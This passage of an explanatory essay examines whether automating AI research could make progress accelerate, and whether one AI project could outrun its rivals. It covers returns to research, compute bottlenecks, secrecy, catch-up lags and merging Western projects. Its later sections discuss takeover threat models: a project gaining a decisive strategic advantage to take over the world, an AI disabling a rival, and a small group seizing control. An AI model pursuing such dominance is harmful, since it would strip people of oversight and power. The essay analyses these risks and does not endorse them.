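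The evidence on λ is worse. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 and say that they know of no good evidence for any value. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates over three fields and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. That λ would mean that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. But the estimate probably includes some of the effect of computing, which grew along with the number of researchers. Tadepalli's model rules out any λ above 1.

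These two values of λ lead to very different forecasts. With a λ of 1.40, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software would take 76 per cent as long as the last, and that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. Davidson and Houlden's median r is only slightly lower, at 1.2 compared with 1.4, but their λ is much lower, and they halve its effect because they attribute half of software progress to experiments rather than thinking. Each doubling then takes 97 per cent as long as the last. Software would have to double 66 times before progress became ten times as fast, and it would reach their ceiling first.

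### Speed against headcount

In Davidson and Houlden's forecast, much of the speed comes from a single jump when AI takes over the research. They assume that each human researcher gives way to 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. In their model, having 30 times as many researchers raises the rate of progress by

30^(0.5 × 0.6) = 2.8

where 0.5 is the share they credit to thinking and 0.6 is λ. Thinking 30 times as fast raises it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Together the two changes make software progress about 15 times as fast. The value of λ affects only the first of them. If λ were 0.4, the larger headcount would double the rate of progress, and if it were 1, the gain would be 5.5, the same as from speed.

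They compare this result with several other estimates. Five AI researchers surveyed expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a fivefold speed-up for an AI that matches the best human programmers, but a 417-fold speed-up for one that exceeds the best researchers in every part of AI research. The gap between these two figures reflects a belief that better judgement about what to work on is worth far more than extra programmers, as Yudkowsky argued about larger brains. The AI Futures Model, a later forecast, calls this judgement "research taste".

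Davidson and Houlden settle on a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. After simulating many combinations of their assumptions, they estimate about a 60 per cent chance that software alone compresses more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it compresses more than ten. New models take time to train, and the longest runs now last three months or more. When Davidson and Houlden assumed that developers would use some of the improvements to shorten training, the results barely changed.

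Two other forecasters, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, approach the jump by imagining an AI company with one-thirtieth as many researchers, each thinking at one-thirtieth of normal speed. Each researcher would do only about 12 days' thinking in a year. Anyone who expects this company to make very slow progress has some reason to expect a large gain from the opposite change. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the smaller headcount alone would cut progress to 36 per cent of its normal rate, and the slower thinking alone to 18 per cent.

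The argument's weakness is that adding researchers may not speed up progress as much as losing them slows it. If every experiment needs exactly one researcher and a fixed amount of computing, losing half the researchers halves progress, but doubling them adds nothing, because the new researchers have no computing for experiments. A fast company would have the same problem, with far more ideas than it could test, while the slow company would have plenty of computing for each idea.

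### Too many researchers to absorb at once

The number of AIs doing research could grow far faster than the number of human researchers ever did. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens per research task, with tasks lasting up to eight hours. If AI were as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than it does now, OpenAI's computing power would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

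In July 2026, Trammell argued that past data cannot show how AI research would absorb such an increase. He thinks that a field, like the robot factory with its engineers, can use only so many researchers productively at any moment. This limit depends on what he calls parallelisation technology, such as software that lets a team of AI agents divide a project and combine their results. In the past, fields usually had fewer researchers than the limit, so historical growth rates contain little information about it.

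Trammell distinguishes three cases. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the standard result holds. If it rises somewhat more slowly, growth still accelerates, but more gradually. If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

A simplified version of his model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the number of researchers rises in proportion to A, the ceiling rises in proportion to A^θ, and the ceiling is already the tighter limit. Using λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 and a first doubling of six months, as before, the results are:

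| θ | Growth | Time to the model's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Accelerates as in the standard model | 32 months |
| 0.7 | Accelerates much more gradually | 12 years |
| 0.625 | Stays at a steady rate | No limit |

All three rows have an r of 1.6, so an r above 1 is necessary but not sufficient for acceleration in this model. A modest difference in θ, which nobody has measured, can delay the explosion by about a decade.

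Trammell accepts that replacing humans with AI may raise the ceiling a great deal at first, since copies may be much easier to coordinate. But that doesn't mean the ceiling would keep rising. He also argues that even with a huge number of chips, a developer couldn't try every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, far more than anyone could store. Researchers therefore have to use early results to choose later experiments, which takes time.

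His objection applies only to the number of researchers. He notes that automation could also speed up research by making each AI researcher more intelligent.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If they can make up for running fewer experiments by planning them better, a huge number of AI researchers could make fast progress on a fixed stock of chips. But if each advance needs a certain number of large experiments, most of the extra researchers would be waiting for results.

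In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out which is closer to the truth by estimating the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, thinking can replace experiments well enough for growth to accelerate when λ exceeds β. If it is below 1, extra thinking eventually stops helping, and growth accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible.

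The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. This suggests that computing and researchers are good substitutes, since otherwise the companies would have needed to spend a larger share on staff. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58.

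But the result reversed when Whitfill and Wu assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share on computing, which in this case suggests that they could not do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

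More efficient software doesn't remove this limit by itself. If an improvement halves the computing that an experiment needs, the developer can also train a more powerful model on the same chips, and a test at the new model's scale takes as much computing as before. To get past the limit, the developer would have to get better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Developers can already make some of these predictions with scaling laws, and more capable AI researchers might extend them. More copies of the same AI researcher would help less, because they would share the same few large experiments.

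Both estimates rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had one press report on how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024, and they applied its 1:3 ratio of research to training to every company and year. This effectively assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is a key input in their second model. They warn that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1, which lies between the two estimates, so their forecast would be too fast if large experiments are indispensable.

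### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

A single r also doesn't distinguish between running more AI researchers and having AI that can do more of the research. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each in his October 2026 paper, and growth keeps accelerating in his model only if both exceed 1. Reducing the computing AI needs isn't enough, because the tasks it can't do delay the rest. But if AI learns new tasks and still needs as much computing for each, the developer has to spread the same computing over more tasks.

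To measure efficiency gains, Tadepalli combined four estimates of how fast the computing needed for a fixed result has fallen. His baseline is a 2.5-fold improvement each year. Comparing this with staff numbers at leading laboratories, which grew about 2.4-fold a year, gives a return of 1.07.

To measure capability, Tadepalli used data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of task that an AI can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person needs. This length doubled about every 131 days after 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing. He estimates from the lengths of METR's 96 tasks that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before. This gives a return of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

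Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of his simulations. He warns that this is not a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of simulations. Estimates of efficiency progress range from about 9 per cent a year to more than threefold. Learning the true rate would remove more uncertainty than learning all the other inputs together.

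If he is right, AI is more likely to fall short because it can't supply enough research labour than because it can't do the tasks. But his model leaves out the computing needed for experiments. It also treats better work on an automated task as equivalent to cheaper work, so it represents an AI with far better judgement than any human as merely more efficient.

### When other industries join the loop

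These models all hold the stock of chips fixed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, research in one industry makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips speed up work on software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth can then accelerate even if no single industry has high enough returns to research to cause this on its own, provided that the combined feedback outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

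In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere made growth infinite within six years. As in the standard model, infinite growth here means extremely fast growth until some limit that the model omits. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* discusses a similar model with a threshold of 13 per cent of tasks, but warns that this low figure assumes the tasks left to humans never hold up the others. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, but a simulation can't show whether it will.

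The wider loop is probably slower to start, because developers can use new software almost immediately, while chip factories take years to build. The wider loop also depends much less on how well copies of one AI work together, since many industries contribute to it.

### How much AI contributes now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, examines whether AI could already keep accelerating its own progress without more human labour or computing power. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper implies that AI does not yet contribute enough to do this, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

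Two of the paper's authors are more cautious in a note published by METR (2026). They call their estimates very loose and a first draft. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, and the answer depends largely on this. They list several possible bottlenecks, including data and computing power for experiments, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

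The most detailed figures come from the AI companies themselves, and outsiders cannot fully check them. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. It also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 per cent in early 2026 to 26 per cent in August. For the second figure, Anthropic divided its work into 378 categories and weighted each by staff time, but it published only the totals. OpenAI and Google say that their staff use AI in nearly all technical work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI cannot yet develop its own successor without human help.

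The share of research work done by AI is a weak measure of how much AI speeds up research. If AI completed 26 per cent of the work instantly and the same staff did the rest at their old pace, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be smaller if people have to check what the AI produces, or larger if AI also speeds up the remaining work or runs experiments that nobody had time for. The amount of code written is an even weaker measure, because a company can write much more code without learning anything new. GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's tests of finding faults in research, which experienced researchers can pass in hours or days.

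Faster progress in recent years doesn't show that the loop sustains itself either. The length of task that AI can complete doubled every 196 days across 2019–2025, but every 131 days after 2023. Over that later period, the laboratories were also more than doubling their staff each year and training with far more computing power, and either change could have caused the acceleration.

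## Could the largest AI project outrun all the others?

How far one AI project can pull ahead depends on how much it discovers and how soon its rivals learn the same things. AI has improved very quickly since 2023, yet several companies have stayed within months of each other, so fast progress alone doesn't put one project far ahead. A leader can also stay far ahead while technology changes slowly. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives the example of silk, which China alone produced for more than two thousand years, partly because it executed people who revealed the method.

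### A leader with 30 per cent of the resources

Suppose one project has 30 per cent of the world's resources for AI research and seven rivals have 10 per cent each. Under R = cN^α, the leader makes 3^α times as many findings as any one rival. Its share of all new findings is therefore

3^α / (3^α + 7)

| α | Leader's share of new findings |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 26% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 1.5 | 43% |
| 2 | 56% |

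The leader outproduces the other seven combined only if 3^α is more than 7, which requires α to be above about 1.77. Most studies of firms put α below 1 for patents and new products. Even Yudkowsky's guess about researchers with smaller brains implies only that α is at least 1.43, and a value of 1.43 would give the leader 41 per cent of total output.

The leader could match the other seven projects with a lower α if they duplicated each other's work. At α = 1.43, it would match them if 31 per cent of their combined findings were duplicates. The leader would also make every finding on problems that only its model could solve, whatever its share of the chips.

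### What happens when findings spread

These shares count the discoveries each project makes itself, but other projects can often use them too. Suppose the projects together make 100 different findings a year, and each immediately learns a fixed fraction of what the others find. The table shows the leader's yearly gain in knowledge as a multiple of one rival's.

| Fraction of findings that spreads | α = 1 | α = 2 |
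|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 25% | 1.46 | 2.26 |
| 50% | 1.18 | 1.47 |
| 90% | 1.02 | 1.06 |

If α is 2 and no discoveries spread between projects, the leader learns nine times as much as a rival each year. If 90 per cent of discoveries spread, the leader still makes nine times as many as a rival but learns only 6 per cent more. A small gap between projects is therefore weak evidence that α is low, because rivals may just be copying quickly.

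### Research aimed at other systems

Bostrom argued that a project could pull ahead even if the rest of the world had more research capability, because most outside research would not be about that project's system. He divided the effort that improves an AI into the AI's own work, its developers' work, and useful work by the rest of the world. A thousand outside teams may contribute less to an AI than its own developers do if each team is improving a different system.

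Tomasik replied with the example of Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. About 15 people built it in roughly four years, but they used tools that millions of others had developed. He thought Watson was a much smaller advance than an AI would need to take over the world, so the disagreement is about how many people such an advance would take. He also cited Anders Sandberg's point that growing knowledge forces researchers to specialise. A small group can't get far ahead in every area because it lacks specialists in most of them, and it would become a large group if it hired them.

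Outside research can also help every project at once. Bostrom used "crossover" for the moment when an AI contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world combined. KatjaGrace notes that most of the improvement before crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is then improving about as fast. Bostrom's argument is strongest if each AI has an unusual design that outside methods don't transfer to, and much weaker if the leading systems are similar enough for one team's training method to work in another team's model.

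### Keeping secrets while using everyone else's ideas

Many people find it implausible that one project could produce more innovations than everyone else combined. J. Storrs Hall similarly argued that a self-improving AI would have to outpace the whole world economy, so it would do better to specialise and sell its services. Tomasik finds this argument fairly convincing. In a comment under KatjaGrace's summary, Christiano wrote that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times as productive and still account for only a modest fraction of world output.

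Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, replied that the leader doesn't need to out-innovate everyone else. A decisive strategic advantage is a technological lead large enough to take over the world, whether or not anyone uses it. Kokotajlo argued that a project could build one up by keeping its own ideas secret and using everyone else's public ones. The 30 per cent example shows how this works, with α = 1 and 100 different findings a year:

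| Who shares findings | Leader learns | Each rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | 10 |
| Everyone | 100 | 100 |
| Only the seven rivals, with everyone | 100 | 70 |
| Only the seven rivals, with each other | 30 | 70 |

If only the rivals publish, the leader learns 30 more findings a year than any rival, even though the rivals together make more than twice as many findings as the leader. If the rivals share only with each other, each learns more than twice as many findings as the leader. Kokotajlo considered such a coalition but thought it would be hard to form, because he believed AI progress depended on a few very able people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would count as one project, so a single project could still end up dominant.

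He assumed that AI progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. He claimed that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If technology changed 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years might be enough to conquer the rest of the world. He put the chance that some project would gain such a lead at 30 per cent or more.

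Secrecy would have to last for several years. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought one company would leak less than an entire economy. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo also expected investors to support a secretive project through years of losses, as Google's parent company had supported DeepMind. A secretive developer can also earn money, because customers can use a model without learning how the developer trained it.

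The rivals might not keep publishing. In the example, a rival that stops publishing still learns 70 findings a year, while the other rivals learn only 60. Each rival therefore has a reason to become secretive too, and the leader would then have fewer public ideas to use.

### The flaw Kokotajlo found

A few months later, Kokotajlo decided that an important part of his argument was wrong. He explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay one year ahead.

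Suppose a leader gains 100 ideas a year, 10 from its own secret research and 90 from public sources, while its rival gains only the public 90. If the leader is 90 ideas ahead, the rival needs a year to reach the leader's present position. Now suppose progress everywhere becomes ten times as fast. The rival gains 900 ideas a year, so it could make up those 90 in about five weeks. After a year at the new pace, the leader has added 100 more secret ideas and is 190 ahead. But the rival could gain 190 ideas in about 11 weeks, so the lead has shrunk from 12 months to less than three.

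Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars speeding up on a ramp to a motorway, one entering three seconds after the other. If every project relies only on its own ideas, the projects are like cars using only their own engines. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If most progress is public, it acts like a strong wind behind both cars that provides most of their acceleration. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. He concluded that staying three years ahead through such a takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

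He still thought a company that did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. The example gives a way to check this. If the leader makes 30 per cent of all findings and its rivals publish everything, its lead grows by 30 findings for every 70 the rivals make. It would be 30 years' worth of ordinary progress ahead once the rivals had made 70 years' worth. That takes seven years if progress is ten times as fast as normal, and about eight months if it is 100 times as fast. With a 10 per cent share, the leader would not get that far ahead until the rivals had made 270 years' worth.

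So his guess is plausible near the fast end of his range, but near the slow end the leader would have to keep its secrets for most of a decade. The calculation also assumes that no rival ever rediscovers those secrets. That assumption is least likely to hold for the most important findings.

### When a few months might be enough

A lead that stays the same length can still become more valuable. Bostrom imagined an AI that takes a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence. It spends nine months reaching crossover, the point after which the AI itself drives most of its further improvement, and three months on the rest. A project that starts six months ahead of its rival would finish three months before the rival reaches crossover, and could use those months to disable the rival.

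The takeoff model with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5 gives a similar result. Suppose two projects follow the same accelerating path four months apart and learn nothing from each other. When the second project starts, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as good. Twenty-four months later, it is ten times as good, although the lead is still four months. If dominance depends on the gap in software quality rather than the lead in months, Kokotajlo's correction is less reassuring. He answered "Maybe" when a reader of his review raised this possibility.

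Both examples leave out copying, which matters more as the leader's methods become more valuable. A rival that stole the leader's model would catch up at once if it had enough chips to run it. But a very advanced leader might be harder to copy. Bostrom suggested that a follower could fall so far behind that it no longer understood the leader's advances or could not use them on its own system. He also thought an AI whose parts all shared its goals would have no unhappy employees for rivals to hire or bribe.

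Bostrom looked at six Cold War technologies, including the atomic bomb, satellites and missiles with several warheads. The second superpower caught up with the first between one month and five years later, often with help from spying or published information. Those delays are much longer than a takeoff of a few days, so he thought two projects were very unlikely to take off that quickly at the same time. If the takeoff lasted months or a few years, two projects might or might not go through it together.

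### Does innovation come in pieces that are too small?

Hanson doubts that one project would get very far ahead. He writes in *How Lumpy AI Services?* that innovation is rarely lumpy enough for that. Most of its value comes from many small improvements, and no team finds more than a fraction of them. Tomasik quotes him saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another. Hanson thinks a project would have to get better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning to become much better at learning in general.

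The 30 per cent example shows why the size of each discovery matters. Suppose α is 1, so the leader has a 30 per cent chance of making any given discovery and each rival has a 10 per cent chance. If a year's progress consists of 1,000 equal discoveries, the leader will almost always make between 27 and 33 per cent of them. If it consists of three large discoveries, the leader has a 22 per cent chance of making at least two, and there is a 41 per cent chance that some project, whether the leader or a rival, will do so. A few large discoveries can put one project far ahead even when returns to size are linear.

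Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI progress can come in large single advances. The program learned the board game Go without studying human games and became stronger than earlier versions that had studied them. Hanson replied that one unusually large advance is weak evidence about the usual size of advances, just as one large earthquake is weak evidence about how common large earthquakes are. Two large advances in a row, he said, would be stronger evidence. AlphaGo Zero's success was also limited to Go, so it didn't show that a single insight could improve hundreds of different skills.

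General AI might still be an exception if one system can learn all those skills together. Hanson was responding to a report in which Eric Drexler proposed that many narrow AI services, often from separate companies, could do what people imagine a single general AI doing. Rohin Shah expected a single general system to do better on most tasks once someone could build one. He noted that in computer vision and language, systems that learned a whole task from data had beaten systems that engineers assembled from designed parts. Another critic argued that complicated tasks often don't divide cleanly, and that services needing similar abilities would be more efficient as one system.

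Hanson compared this with the old prediction that capitalism would produce a few giant firms, which most scholars now reject. He also thought the critics understated how much internal structure AI systems have.

Shah was largely right that general models would take over work that once needed specialised systems, since a single language model now translates, writes code and solves mathematical problems. But several companies sell such models, so a general system need not give its owner a monopoly. Hanson's claim about competing projects has held up better than Drexler's vision of narrow services.

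### How quickly rivals catch up

Much of the current evidence concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index. It uses the index to measure how long ago the best closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, reached the level of the best open ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives estimates for more specific skills.

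| Comparison | Time behind | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, overall index | 3 months on average | Epoch AI, October 2025 |
| Open-weight models, overall index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Open-weight models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Open-weight models, computer security | 6–7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
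| Chinese models behind American ones, overall index, since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI, data to December 2025 |

The gap between the top closed developers can be even smaller. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed OpenAI's o1 at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 took the record back 16 days later. Both leads were within the index's margin of error, so the two companies were roughly level.

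Some of these estimates are probably too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI puts the gap at four months, or eight points on its index, but the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points would take about seven months.

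A follower can also match an old model after the leader has moved on. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4's score of 51 on another index about three and a half months after GPT-5.4 appeared, but by June 2026 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Nor does a small difference in scores show how many months it would take to close. For example, *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) gives Stanford University's estimate of a 2.7 per cent performance gap between the best American and Chinese models.

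Even if the true lags are twice as long, they would typically be between half a year and a little over a year of ordinary progress. That is far less than the 30 years' worth that Kokotajlo thought a leader would need, but at least as long as the six-month lead in Bostrom's example. Present lags are therefore reassuring if a takeoff is gradual and ideas keep spreading, but much less so if progress speeds up sharply and the leader keeps its methods secret.

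These measurements also cover only models that outsiders can test. If the leading companies stopped releasing their best models, as Kokotajlo imagined, the published gaps could stay small while the real ones grew.

### Merging the projects

A government could create a dominant project by merging several. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if the United States and its allies did this. Pooling the projects' chips would probably speed up development, because the merged project could use them all for one system. Security might also improve, since there would be fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them.

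Whether the leader and its seven rivals would make more discoveries after merging depends on α and on how much they had been repeating each other's work. At α = 0.8, the merged project would make more discoveries only if more than a third of the separate projects' findings were repeats. Merging could also let a larger number of able researchers work together, and it would let them use a more capable model than any of the projects could train alone. That model might help more than the extra copies.

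Forethought expects bureaucracy and weaker innovation to cancel some of the gain. If AI workers avoid the frictions of human organisations, as Dai hopes, bureaucracy might matter less, though a government project would still have human managers and political supervision. Competition pushes companies to develop new methods and sell better systems to more people at lower prices. It can push them to neglect safety, but it also gives them reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research. A merger would remove much of the pressure to race within the West, though teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could also reduce racing without a merger.

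Merging American projects would also have an uncertain effect on the country's lead over China. A longer lead could give the United States time to slow down at a dangerous stage. But China might respond to the merger by combining its own projects, trying harder to steal the American model or blockading Taiwan, which makes many of the world's most advanced chips. These responses could leave the lead unchanged or shorten it.

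Forethought worries most about the concentration of power. With no Western competitor, a merged project would have less reason to sell its best systems, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose misconduct. It would also work closely with the government, which would make it easier for a small group to seize control. Forethought thinks merging would probably do more harm than good, but it stresses that this is very uncertain and that how well either arrangement is run matters more than whether the projects merge.

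Forethought doesn't think a single project is inevitable. Expensive training favours fewer developers, but if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two companies could split the market and both make a profit. Governments could also limit a leader without a merger. They could require it to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing its best model used. Effective computing counts better software as extra computing. The leader would keep an advantage, but its rivals would regularly receive a recent model to build on, even if the leader published none of its methods.
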